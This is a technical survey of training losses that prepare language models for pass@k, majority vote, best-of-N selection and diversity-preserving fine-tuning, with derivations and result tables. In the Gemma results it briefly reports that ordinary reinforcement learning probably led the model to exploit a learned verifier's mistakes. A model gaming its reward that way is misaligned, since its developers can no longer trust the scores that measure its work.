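Pass@k applies when the user can recognise a correct answer. Other users take a vote or pick the answer with the highest score. Ousherovitch and Tewari's Compute Aligned Training extends the method to these cases by treating the selection procedure as an operator, a function that turns the model's probability distribution over answers into the distribution of answers the user receives.

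Let P be the probability that the whole procedure returns the correct answer. The loss is −log P instead of −log p. If P depends only on p and on fixed settings such as N, the gradient is again the cross-entropy gradient times a weight:

w = (p / P) × dP/dp

The weight is the percentage by which P rises when p rises by 1%, so it is close to zero when the procedure is already almost certain to succeed.

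For pass@N, P is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and w equals F exactly because P does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. Direct coverage optimization is therefore one case of the general rule.

Majority vote is harder, since the correct answer has to beat each wrong one. An answer with probability 0.35 will usually win if the strongest wrong answer has probability 0.1 and lose if it has 0.5. An exact gradient would have to follow the probabilities of all the wrong answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari simplify this in two ways. They count the vote as won when the correct answer gets at least v of the N votes, where v is a fixed number. They also leave out the terms for changes in the probabilities of wrong answers. The weight becomes

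w = v × (probability of exactly v correct answers) / (probability of at least v)

With v = 1, this weight is F. With N = 16 and v = 4, it is close to 4 when p is very small, 1.5 at p = 0.25, and 0.11 at p = 0.5. The model learns most from problems where the correct answer does not yet get enough votes, and almost nothing from those where it would get them easily. But weights above 1 can make training less stable. When N is large and v is around N/2, hard examples can have dozens of times their usual influence. The pass@N version avoids this problem because F never exceeds 1.

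The researchers checked the second simplification on 81 MATH problems with eight votes. Their shortened gradient was too large by 24% on average, assuming that a gain for the correct answer takes probability from the wrong answers in proportion to their probabilities. They did not check the error from using a fixed v, which could be larger because the number of votes needed to win varies from problem to problem.

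### Small gains for majority vote

For the vote experiments, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral-7B on written solutions to the three easier levels of MATH. The table gives the accuracy of the winning answer.

| Training loss | 1 vote | 8 votes | 16 votes | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.9% | 23.3% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| N = 8 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 25.7% |
| N = 16 | 22.4% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
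| N = 64 | 21.4% | 23.7% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Each model beat cross-entropy by 1 to 2.3 points at the budget it was trained for, but the standard errors are around 2 points. The models trained for N = 8 and N = 16 beat cross-entropy at every number of votes, which is mildly encouraging. However, the researchers tried several values of v and kept the best for each budget, which gives the new loss more chances to come out ahead. With N = 64, the loosest setting they tried (16 votes out of 64) did worse than cross-entropy.

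The best N also no longer matches k. The model trained for 16 votes did best throughout, even with 64 votes. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that training was noisier at N = 64 or that v was better chosen at N = 16.

Their substitute for p may be a more basic problem. To avoid sampling, they use the probability of the single reference solution, including its reasoning. As in the 100-token example above, this is usually far below the probability of the final answer. The weight then stays close to v for most examples, whether or not the model usually answers them correctly, so it can't serve its purpose of concentrating training on problems where the vote is close. Chen, Raventós and colleagues' sampled estimate would address this, but with the drawback already described.

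Training directly against the wrong answers, which the simplified weight leaves out, may also help. In a small trial, Ousherovitch and Tewari sampled four alternative tokens at each position of the reference solution and trained the model to score them below the correct token. With 64 samples, this loss gave a majority-vote accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 17.6% for the weighted loss and 16.2% for cross-entropy. These differences are too small to be conclusive.

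### Reinforcement learning and protein sequences

The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply GRPO's usual score for each sampled answer by a weight. Maximising P rather than its logarithm gives the weight N(1 − p)^(N−1) for pass@N. This weight can be as large as N on hard problems, so they used F in their main runs for stability.

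Training used only four sampled answers per problem from Mistral-7B, even when the loss was set for N = 16. With N = 16, the trained model's pass@32 on MATH was 40.0%, compared with 37.2% for the version without the logarithm and 35.8% for standard GRPO. Its pass@1 was the same as standard GRPO's, at 8.3%. Training for a majority vote over four answers raised accuracy with 16 votes from 19.2% to 23.0%, while training for eight votes raised it to only 20.9%. Standard errors are again about 2 points, so these gains are suggestive at best. The pass@N runs also used the probability of the entire sampled text for p, so F was probably close to constant across most answers.

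The researchers also fine-tuned a model using the loss with N = 16, then trained it with ordinary GRPO. Its final pass@1 on 100 questions was 5.6%, compared with 4.1% when the fine-tuning used cross-entropy. A difference of one or two questions is weak evidence, but it suggests the loss might be useful even when the user wants a single answer.

In their last tests, they trained ProtGPT2, a language model that generates protein sequences, for best-of-N. The weight for each sequence is N u^(N−1), where u is the share of other samples with a lower reward, so training concentrates on the best sequences. With N = 8, a sequence better than 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and one better than half of them has a weight of 0.06.

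In the first test, the reward depended on the share of water-repelling amino acids. It had a low peak at 35%, a much higher one at 75%, and a penalty in between. Standard reinforcement learning stayed near the low peak, with an average reward of 3.2. Training with N = 8 moved the model past the penalty to the high peak and raised the average to 9.8. The new objective thus improved even a single sample, because it kept the model from getting stuck near the low peak.

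The second test gave the model one sequence and asked for another with the opposite water-repelling character. The usual trade-off returned, with N = 8 training lowering the average reward of a single sample from 7.3 to 5.7 but raising the expected best of 32 from 8.9 to 9.9, out of a possible 10. These rewards come from simple formulas rather than laboratory measurements, so the experiment tests the training method, not the usefulness of the proteins.

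## Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning: training for a verifier that picks one answer

Direct coverage optimization assumes a reliable checker, but many users have only a learned verifier, which sometimes scores a wrong answer above a right one. In that case, a developer can train the model so that the answer the verifier picks is more likely to be right. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out how to do this in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), which gave inference-aware fine-tuning its name.

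They treat the user's procedure as an operator on the model's distribution over answers, as Ousherovitch and Tewari later did. Ordinary SFT maximises the log-probability that one sample matches the reference answer, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of one sample. The inference-aware versions apply the same goals to the returned answer:

- supervised: maximise the average of log P(the procedure returns the reference answer)
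- reinforcement learning: maximise the average reward of the answer the procedure returns

The inference procedure could also be a search or a round of self-correction, but Chow and colleagues develop the method only for best-of-N. Direct coverage optimization is the supervised objective for a perfect verifier, and other groups have since used reinforcement learning to train on pass@k.

### Best-of-N as a reweighted distribution

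Gradient training needs an objective that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Picking the highest-scoring answer is not smooth, because a small change in its inputs usually leaves the choice unchanged and occasionally switches it to another answer. Chow and colleagues reject smooth substitutes for this step as inaccurate and computationally demanding. They work instead with the probability that best-of-N returns each possible answer.

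Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-N returns that answer only if one draw produces it and the other N − 1 all score lower. If every answer is rare, this happens with probability N u^(N−1) times the model's probability for the answer. Ousherovitch and Tewari used the same weight, N u^(N−1), for protein sequences. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact formula, which also covers common answers and ties.

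Chow and colleagues replace this with an approximation that is easier to differentiate:

best-of-N probability ∝ model's probability × exp(λu)

It comes from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They showed that, among distributions within a given KL divergence of the original model, the one that beats the original most often has this exponential form. Best-of-N wins N/(N + 1) of comparisons with the original model, which is never more than one percentage point below the best possible at the same KL divergence. The constant λ is set so that the optimal distribution has the same KL divergence from the original as best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives a λ of about 4.9 for N = 4 and 33 for N = 32.

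The table compares the exact and approximate factors by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability.

| Share of answers scoring lower (u) | N = 4, exact | N = 4, approximate | N = 32, exact | N = 32, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 23.4 | 23.7 |

At N = 32, which the team used for its main results, the approximation is very close. But it assumes that no two answers have the same score, which is false if the verifier only marks answers right or wrong, because all the correct answers then tie, as do all the wrong ones. On a problem with p = 0.01, best-of-32 returns a correct answer 27.5% of the time, while the approximation, with ties counted as wins, gives 1.4%.

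### The supervised loss, term by term

Suppose the model gives the reference answer a probability of p, and let u be the reference answer's win rate against the model's own answers. Taking the logarithm of the approximation gives the quantity to maximise:

log p + λu − log Z

Here Z is the number that makes the reweighted probabilities add up to one.

The term log p is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, so it raises the probability of the reference answer in the usual way.

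The term λu raises the reference answer's win rate. Training doesn't change the verifier, so the win rate can rise only if the model gives less probability to answers that outscore the reference. This helps if they are wrong answers that the verifier overrates, but hurts if they are correct. The term doesn't directly reward variety, although Chow and colleagues describe it as encouraging exploration. The reference would also have a high win rate against a model that always gave the same low-scoring answer.

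The gradient of the −log Z term lowers the probability of the answer that best-of-N currently returns and cancels the win-rate term's effect on that answer. If best-of-N already returns the reference answer, this gradient cancels the gradients of the other two terms and learning stops, much as it does in direct coverage optimization when F is close to zero.

The brake suits short answers better than long ones. Best-of-N almost never reproduces a long reference solution word for word, so the exact cancellation rarely happens. The brake may also have no effect on average. If there are no ties, a model's own answers, ranked against one another, have win rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z is then the same for every model, so its gradient is zero on average, and the loss reduces to cross-entropy plus the win-rate term. This holds only roughly in practice, because the team uses a smoothed win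 rate that depends on the size of the score difference.

The supervised version also needs sampling. At every update, the model writes N answers to each prompt and the verifier scores them.

### Right-or-wrong rewards lead back to F

With a perfect verifier, the calculation needs no approximation. Let p again be the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, whose gradient is N(1 − p)^(N−1) times the gradient of p.

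Let G be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, averaged over the model's correct answers. The gradient of p is then pG, and the gradient of best-of-N success is

N p (1 − p)^(N−1) G

One of Chow and colleagues' methods learns only from correct answers. It draws N answers, keeps a correct one if there is any, and raises its probability. Since this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, each correct answer needs the weight

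N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

for the average to come out right. The paper writes the weight in terms of the failure rate, 1 − p, but it is identical to the factor F of direct coverage optimization.

The same weight affects very hard problems differently in the two methods. Direct coverage optimization has a reference answer for every problem, so it can always apply F. The reinforcement learning method learns from a problem only when sampling produces a correct answer, so it maximises pass@N instead of its logarithm.

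### The weight on wrong answers

Another method also learns from wrong answers. If best-of-N returns a correct answer, the weight is N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N). If it returns a wrong one, the weight is N(1 − p)/p. The paper's formula adds the two terms, so training would raise the probability of wrong answers. However, the paper's text describes the opposite, and its pseudocode subtracts the wrong-answer term.

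The formula is correct for pass@N. Because the model's probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of correct answers is the same change as lowering the probability of wrong ones. If H is the average gradient over wrong answers, then pG + (1 − p)H = 0. Adding the formula's two parts and substituting for H gives exactly N p (1 − p)^(N−1) G. The weight on correct answers is too large by a factor of 1/p, and the part for wrong answers cancels the excess.

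Subtracting that part still moves the model in the right direction on each problem, but the step is (2 − p)/p times too large. The factor is 3 at p = 0.5 and 199 at p = 0.01. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they maximised an objective that puts much more weight on hard problems than pass@N does, as a logarithm would.

Either way, the weights can be extreme. At N = 32 and p = 0.01, a correct answer has a weight of 85 and a wrong one 3,168. The team limits its estimates of the failure rate to between 0.01 and 0.99 but still suspects that this method became unstable at N = 32. A steadier update with the same average gradient multiplies the ordinary reinforcement learning weights, 1 − p for correct answers and −p for wrong ones, by N(1 − p)^(N−1).

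### When more samples lower accuracy

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall when their learned verifier chose from too many candidates. To see how large the fall can be, suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, 79% are wrong with low scores, and 1% are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N answers include at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. Accuracy rises from 20% with one answer to 83% with 14, then falls to 37% with 100, although pass@100 is almost 100%.

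Temperature changes how common the misleading answers are. If a higher temperature tripled their share to 3% without changing the share of correct answers, accuracy would peak at 67% with nine answers and fall to 5% with 100.

Chow and colleagues found this pattern when they sampled from Gemma-2-2B on MATH at different temperatures. With a perfect checker, more answers always helped, and the best temperature rose with N. Low temperatures were generally better with a learned verifier. Accuracy then improved with N at very low temperatures but eventually fell at higher ones, and the higher the temperature, the faster it fell. The decline was milder with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but they also used a larger verifier, so either change could be responsible.

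They also looked up the best combination of temperature and N for each problem. Easy problems did well at a low temperature with any N, while hard ones needed a higher temperature and more answers. Because they chose each problem's best setting after seeing the results, some settings will have won by luck, so the pattern is probably less sharp than it looks. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues also warn, based on a theoretical analysis, that naively adding samples can make results worse when the reward model is imperfect.

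The reinforcement learning method for a learned verifier accounts for such errors by having the verifier pick one of the N answers but basing the reward on whether that pick matches the known answer. If the pick is right, training raises its probability and lowers that of answers the verifier would have scored higher. If the pick is wrong, training does the reverse. The model learns to avoid wrong answers that this particular verifier would pick.

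### Results with Gemma-2-2B

The team trained Gemma-2-2B on 12,000 MATH problems and tested it on 500. The verifier was another Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained to predict whether an answer is correct. For code, the team trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, using unit tests to check answers.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Best result with best-of-N-aware training |
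|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with the learned verifier | 26.8% | poor (no figure given) | 30.8% |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | slightly lower | 67.0% |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 59.8% | 67.1% |

In the last column, the first result came from training with the learned verifier, the second from using the true reward as the verifier, and the third from the positive-only method with weight F.

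The pass@32 result is the strongest of the three. If we treat the scores as independent, the 7-point gain is about 2.3 times its standard error, while the 4-point gain in best-of-32 accuracy is 1.4 times its standard error. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the scores correspond to 101 solved before training, 110 after best-of-N-aware training and 98 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The loss of three problems after ordinary reinforcement learning fits the expected pattern but could easily be due to chance.

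Training for the learned verifier also raised single-answer accuracy from about 22% to 26%, as large a gain as in best-of-32 accuracy. In these rounded figures, letting the verifier choose among 32 answers added just under 5 points both before and after training. So the model gave better answers overall but showed little sign of having learned to use the extra tries better. The method still clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning with the same verifier as its reward, which did poorly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

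The same training improved pass@k only slightly, and the methods that used the true reward in place of the verifier improved best-of-32 accuracy much less than training with the verifier did. A developer therefore has to know how the user will choose an answer as well as how many the user will draw. Best-of-N accuracy also depends heavily on the verifier. Before training, Gemma's 32 answers included a correct one for 60% of the problems, but the verifier picked a correct answer for only 26.8%, not far above the 22% expected from a random pick.

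Plain SFT on correct solutions written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger Google model, lowered both best-of-N accuracy and pass@N. The team suggests overfitting or poor generalisation as the cause. The supervised best-of-N-aware loss did considerably better than plain SFT, and worked best with N = 32, but the team turned to reinforcement learning for substantial gains over the model before fine-tuning.

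Other results make the size of the benefit less certain. When the team trained for N = 16 instead of 32, the three methods meant to raise pass@N scored between 58% and 60% at pass@32, no better than the untrained model. In theory, training for half the test budget should lower the score only slightly, and in Ousherovitch and Tewari's experiments a similar mismatch lowered it by a point or two. The 67% may therefore be partly due to one favourable run. It also came from a method that applies the reweighting approximation to right-or-wrong scores, where the approximation is poor.

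The team also fine-tuned Gemma on four sets of its own answers: those the verifier scored highest, majority-vote winners, a sample weighted by verifier score, and all 16 answers to each problem. All four improved best-of-N accuracy, though less than training with the verifier in the loop. Training a model on an unselected sample of its own answers should hardly change it, so the improvement from the last set suggests that part of these differences is noise.

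The trained models outperformed the original on Functional MATH and MathOdyssey, two problem sets they had not trained on. They also stayed ahead at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.5, although training used only T = 1. The model trained with the verifier lost less accuracy than the original at high temperatures, which suggests that it produced fewer misleading answers. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

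### Teaching one sample to match the best of N

*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) groups this work with BOND (best-of-N distillation) as inference-aware training. Chow and colleagues prepare a model for users who will draw N answers, whereas BOND is for users who want best-of-N quality from a single answer.

Sessa and colleagues train the model to match the distribution of answers that best-of-N would return from the original model. With a perfect verifier and exact imitation, this would not reduce pass@k. At N = 16, the probability of solving a problem with one answer would rise from p = 0.05 to p = 0.56, and k answers from the new model would be as likely to include a correct one as 16k from the original. Pass@k could fall if the imitation is inexact or if the verifier is fallible, since the model would learn to repeat wrong answers that the verifier scores highly.

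When a model can't imitate best-of-N exactly, its errors depend on how the loss measures the mismatch. One measure penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-N would return. Minimising this measure amounts to SFT on the winning answers, and can make the model spread probability too widely. The reverse measure penalises answers that best-of-N would rarely return, and can make the model collapse onto a few answers. BOND uses a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence. In a summarisation test with N = 8, equal weights kept both mismatches low, and the summaries ranked about as high by reward as those produced by training on the reverse measure alone.

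Imitating best-of-N takes a lot of compute when N is large, so BOND, a method from Sessa and colleagues, repeatedly imitates best-of-two instead. The best of two answers from a best-of-two model is equivalent to the best of four from the original, and ten exact rounds would be equivalent to the best of 1,024. In the practical version, each update needs one answer from the current model and two from a slowly moving average of its earlier versions. Google used this method to fine-tune its Gemma 1.1 chat models. Chow and colleagues propose using BOND within their training method, so that one sample from a distilled copy could replace N new samples.

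Gui and colleagues pursue the same aim as BOND with a fixed set of training data. Their method, BoNBoN, draws eight answers to each prompt from the original model and trains on the best and the worst. SFT on the best answer alone improved the model only marginally. The model learned faster with a loss that compares the best answer with the worst, but this loss constrains only the ratio of their probabilities, so training can lower both as long as the worst falls further. The lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

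BoNBoN combines the two losses, using a theoretically derived target for how far apart the two answers should move. For N answers, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst should rise by (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or about 18 for N = 8. In tests with Pythia-2.8B on dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN beat the original model more often than other methods did for the same change in answer length. Some settings of the competing methods matched its win rate but nearly doubled the length of the answers. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-N, to avoid the computation needed to draw N answers.

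### Changing the reward to suit the procedure

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) also consider a user who draws several answers, but they judge the returned answer by preference instead of correctness. They draw and select answers in the same way from the trained model and the original, and maximise how often the trained model's returned answer is preferred, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They prove that there is always a transformed reward for which ordinary reinforcement learning with the same penalty gives the best model for this objective. A developer could therefore keep the usual training algorithm and change only the reward.

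The ideal transformation depends on the trained model, which makes it impractical to compute. Balashankar and colleagues use a fixed formula instead. They first replace each answer's reward with its rank among 100 answers from the original model to the same prompt, scaled to a number u between 0 and 1. For best-of-4, they then use exp(10u) as the reward. An answer better than 90% of the original model's answers gets 37% of the maximum reward, while a median answer gets less than 1%. This trains the model to produce occasional excellent answers, since the user will discard the rest.

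They tested the method on PaLM-2 S, a Google model. With best-of-4, its win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summaries. Training with the same rewards also beat the other methods when the user drew 2 or 32 answers, so the choice of N again did not have to be exact. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the answers. It agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with one another.

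The framework also covers cases where occasional bad answers are dangerous. Someone trying to get harmful output from a model can sample repeatedly and keep the worst answer, so the developer wants the worst of N answers to be as harmless as possible. For this case, Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10u) as the reward, which penalises the lowest-ranked answers heavily and hardly distinguishes among the rest. This raised the win rate for the worst of four answers by up to 5% over the best competing method.

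## Losses that preserve diversity without assuming a number of samples

Direct coverage optimization and best-of-N-aware training both need a value for N before training starts. Other methods change SFT to keep the model's answers diverse in general, so the user can decide later how many to draw. Most of their losses act on single tokens, so they take little more compute than cross-entropy even when the model writes out long reasoning. But a model can also become more varied by giving more wrong answers.

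### GEM: lowering fewer alternatives

At each position in a reference answer, cross-entropy raises the score of the reference token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, see two faults in this. First, it lowers the scores of sensible alternatives, such as "tea" when the reference is "I like coffee". Second, it keeps raising the reference token's score until that token has probability 1.

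Their alternative, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), adds a second distribution over tokens, q, which controls how much each alternative loses. The two distributions play a game. The model, f, minimises

(average of log f(y) over tokens y drawn from q) − log f(reference token)

while q maximises the average of log f(y) plus β times its own entropy. The best q is simply the model's own distribution at temperature β, so GEM needs no second network. With β = 1, GEM is ordinary cross-entropy. With β = 0, only the most probable token loses score, and learning stops once that token is the reference. The team uses β = 0.7.

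The table shows how much one update changes each token's score, before multiplying by the learning rate, when "coffee" is the reference.

| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | GEM, β = 0.7 | GEM, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1 |
| milk | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 | +1 |
| juice | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0 |

Compared with cross-entropy, GEM concentrates the reduction in scores more on the leading alternative and less on unlikely ones. Its updates also shrink sooner as the reference token's probability rises. If the reference token has probability 0.9 and one other token has 0.1, cross-entropy raises the reference token's score by 0.10 and GEM raises it by 0.04.

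Li and colleagues prove that the game settles where the model's probabilities are proportional to the data's probabilities raised to the power β. This distribution also minimises the reverse KL divergence from the data with an entropy bonus of weight 1/β − 1. If one token follows a prompt 90% of the time in the data and another 10%, the optimum is 90% and 10% under cross-entropy, but 82% and 18% under GEM with β = 0.7.

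Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) prove in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that GEM's gradient is the gradient of cross-entropy computed at temperature β. With β = 0.7, GEM therefore trains the model to match its data when sampled at T = 0.7, and at T = 1 its answers should be more random than the data. Fine-tuning usually stops well before the model reaches this match, so GEM can still differ from ordinary SFT sampled at a higher temperature.

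Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 general instructions. The entropy of its predictions was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, pass@1 was nearly the same with both losses (32.6% and 32.7%), but GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5% to 82.5%. On GSM8K, GEM raised pass@16 from 88.8% to 91.1% and the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers from 67.3% to 69.5%. If we treat the scores as independent, the gain in HumanEval pass@100 is about 1.5 times its standard error, and the gain in GSM8K pass@16 is about twice its standard error.

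Part of the gain may come from temperature. The team sampled from every model at T = 0.6, but a GEM model at the optimum of its loss would behave at 0.6 like a cross-entropy model sampled at 0.86, and higher temperatures generally work better when a model gets a hundred tries. However, a higher temperature usually lowers pass@1, and GEM's pass@1 was unchanged, which suggests that temperature does not explain the whole gain.

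Adding an entropy bonus directly to cross-entropy is simpler than GEM, but when Li and colleagues tried it, the model inserted fragments of foreign words and code into otherwise sensible sentences. The bonus raises the scores of very improbable tokens, and most of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would be nonsense at any given point. GEM only lowers the scores of these tokens by less than cross-entropy does.

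Other groups have had mixed results with GEM. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of subjects and tested it on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Compared with cross-entropy, GEM lowered pass@1 on all four by 0.6 to 3.7 points and changed pass@k (with k between 10 and 32) by −2.2 to +1.1 points. This is disappointing because *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) places GEM among the losses suited to strong base models.

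### Neglected patterns and forgotten knowledge

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes for the loss of diversity. The model learns the common patterns in its fine-tuning data and neglects the rare ones, which they call ignorance. It also loses some of the variety it learned in pretraining, which they call forgetting.

They first checked that SFT reduces diversity in larger models than earlier work had covered. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers. They drew ten answers to each prompt and used Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, to measure the overlap in words and phrases. On short everyday questions, training with cross-entropy increased the overlap in all six models. In Mistral-12B, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5. When the models finished short stories, overlap increased in five of the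 six. The exception, Qwen3-8B, had been through further training before the experiment.

So a single pass through the data is enough to narrow a model's wording. The experiment doesn't show which cause is responsible. Alpaca has only one answer per prompt, and its answers are all written in a similar way, so the narrow-teacher explanation from the Olmo 3 study would also fit.

To address both causes, Klypa and Cherednichenko combine GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. Let p be the probability of the reference token and p_β its probability at temperature β. Their tempered focal loss, TOFU, is

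loss = −g(p, γ) × β × log p_β

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

Training treats g as a fixed weight when computing the gradient. This g equals the factor by which ordinary focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, multiplies the cross-entropy gradient. The researchers chose γ = 3 and β = 0.8 in a small search.

The table compares two reference tokens, one with probability 0.9 and one with 0.1. The TOFU entries are for the case where a single other token has all the remaining probability.

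| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.105 | 2.30 | 22 |
| Increase in score, cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| Focal weight g | 0.0038 | 1.29 | 335 |
| Increase in score, focal loss | 0.0004 | 1.16 | 3,000 |
| Increase in score, TOFU | 0.0002 | 1.21 | 5,200 |

Cross-entropy already pushes nine times harder on the less likely token. With the focal weight, learning on the likely token practically stops.

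The focal weight is close to the factor F in direct coverage optimization. When p is near 1, both g and F with N = γ + 1 are approximately (γ + 1)(1 − p)^γ. At p = 0.9, F with N = 4 is 0.0036. The two differ more at low probabilities, where F never exceeds 1. A loss with γ = 3 therefore includes something like a budget of four tries per token, much like the step-wise loss for Lean proofs with N_eff = 4, but the developer doesn't derive γ from the number of answers the user will draw.

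With TOFU, Mistral-12B's overlap on the short questions was 21.2, compared with 27.7 for GEM and 44.5 for cross-entropy. A language model rated the answers' quality 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, respectively. Focal loss alone and GEM alone also increased diversity, which Klypa and Cherednichenko take as support for their two causes. But both losses also restrain confidence, so the result fits the simpler overconfidence explanation equally well. Another loss, λ-PR, reduced overlap to 2.9, well below the pretrained model's, but quality fell to 2.0.

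Pass@k is a better test of whether the variety is useful. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 worked solutions and drew 16 answers to each test problem. MinervaMath has 272 quantitative science problems.

| Test | Score | Cross-entropy | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | pass@1 | 54.2% | 59.0% | 53.8% |
| | pass@16 | 84.8% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| MinervaMath | pass@1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 14.7% |
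| | pass@16 | 30.9% | 34.9% | 38.6% |
| GSM8K | pass@1 | 60.1% | 61.5% | 46.8% |
| | pass@16 | 81.7% | 76.2% | 88.0% |

TOFU had the highest pass@16 on all three tests, as it did with the two other models they tried. However, they sampled at T = 1 after cross-entropy training and at T = 0.3 after GEM or TOFU training, because GEM and TOFU gave unstable results at T = 1. The table therefore compares combinations of loss and temperature, and a better temperature for cross-entropy might have closed some of the gap. The instability suggests that the flatter distributions contained many tokens that derail a long solution.

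### Adding variety only where there is a choice

Most tokens in a worked solution leave little room for choice. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) added an entropy bonus to SFT at every token, including these. The bonus raised entropy both where the model was uncertain and where it was stating a fact or a number, and pass@32 did not improve. Limiting the bonus to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy gave better results on tests of general knowledge and science.

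*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) applies the same principle with a simple rule. If the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens at a position sum to less than a threshold, it adds (p − ½)² to the cross-entropy loss, where p is again the probability of the reference token. In the paper's best setting, this applies to about 30% of positions.

They describe the added term as pulling p towards 0.5, but at the strength they use, the combined loss keeps falling as p rises to 1. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times (1 − p)(1 + 2p), a factor of 0.28 at p = 0.9 and 1.08 at p = 0.1. The method therefore slows learning at the selected tokens much less than the focal weight does, and it uses ordinary cross-entropy wherever the model is already sure.

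With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SED-SFT lowered the overlap between answers to AIME problems from 43.1 to 35.6. Average single-answer accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 22.0%, against 22.3% for cross-entropy. Chen, Liu and Meng do not report pass@k. They judge the benefit by accuracy after further reinforcement learning, which was 37.7% against 35.7% for cross-entropy with the Llama model, and 57.2% against 56.0% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama gain depends heavily on the threshold, and was less than 0.1 points when they applied the term to 50% or 20% of positions instead of 30%.

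Wang, Gu and colleagues' method, CurioSFT, uses self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to a copy of itself. The copy is a slowly moving average of the model, sampled at a temperature between 1.1 and 1.5, with higher temperatures at tokens where the copy is already uncertain. Because temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, the copy spreads probability mainly over continuations that were already plausible.

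After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for three epochs on 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its average single-answer accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.0% with CurioSFT, 49.3% with GEM and 48.5% with cross-entropy. GEM had the highest entropy, at 0.66 compared with 0.43 for CurioSFT, but was less accurate than CurioSFT. After reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 58.7% with CurioSFT, 56.2% with GEM and 53.7% with cross-entropy. CurioSFT makes each update about 25% slower.

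### Using the pretrained model as a guide

TOFU gives extra weight to reference tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) give these tokens less weight, arguing that fitting them distorts what the model learned in pretraining. They multiply each token's cross-entropy by the probability that the model gave it before fine-tuning. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, whereas their focal weights would be 0.004 and 1.29.

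An earlier method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), uses the same formula with the current model's probabilities. This creates a feedback loop in which likely tokens get large weights, training makes them more likely, and their weights grow further, while unlikely tokens contribute less and less to training. PriFT avoids this loop by computing the weights once, from the frozen pretrained model.

The PriFT-mass variant keeps or drops each reference token instead of weighting it. It adds up the pretrained probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the reference token, and keeps the reference token if the total is at least 0.5. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it would keep either of the first two as a training target and drop the third. Malladi and colleagues filter whole answers instead of individual tokens.

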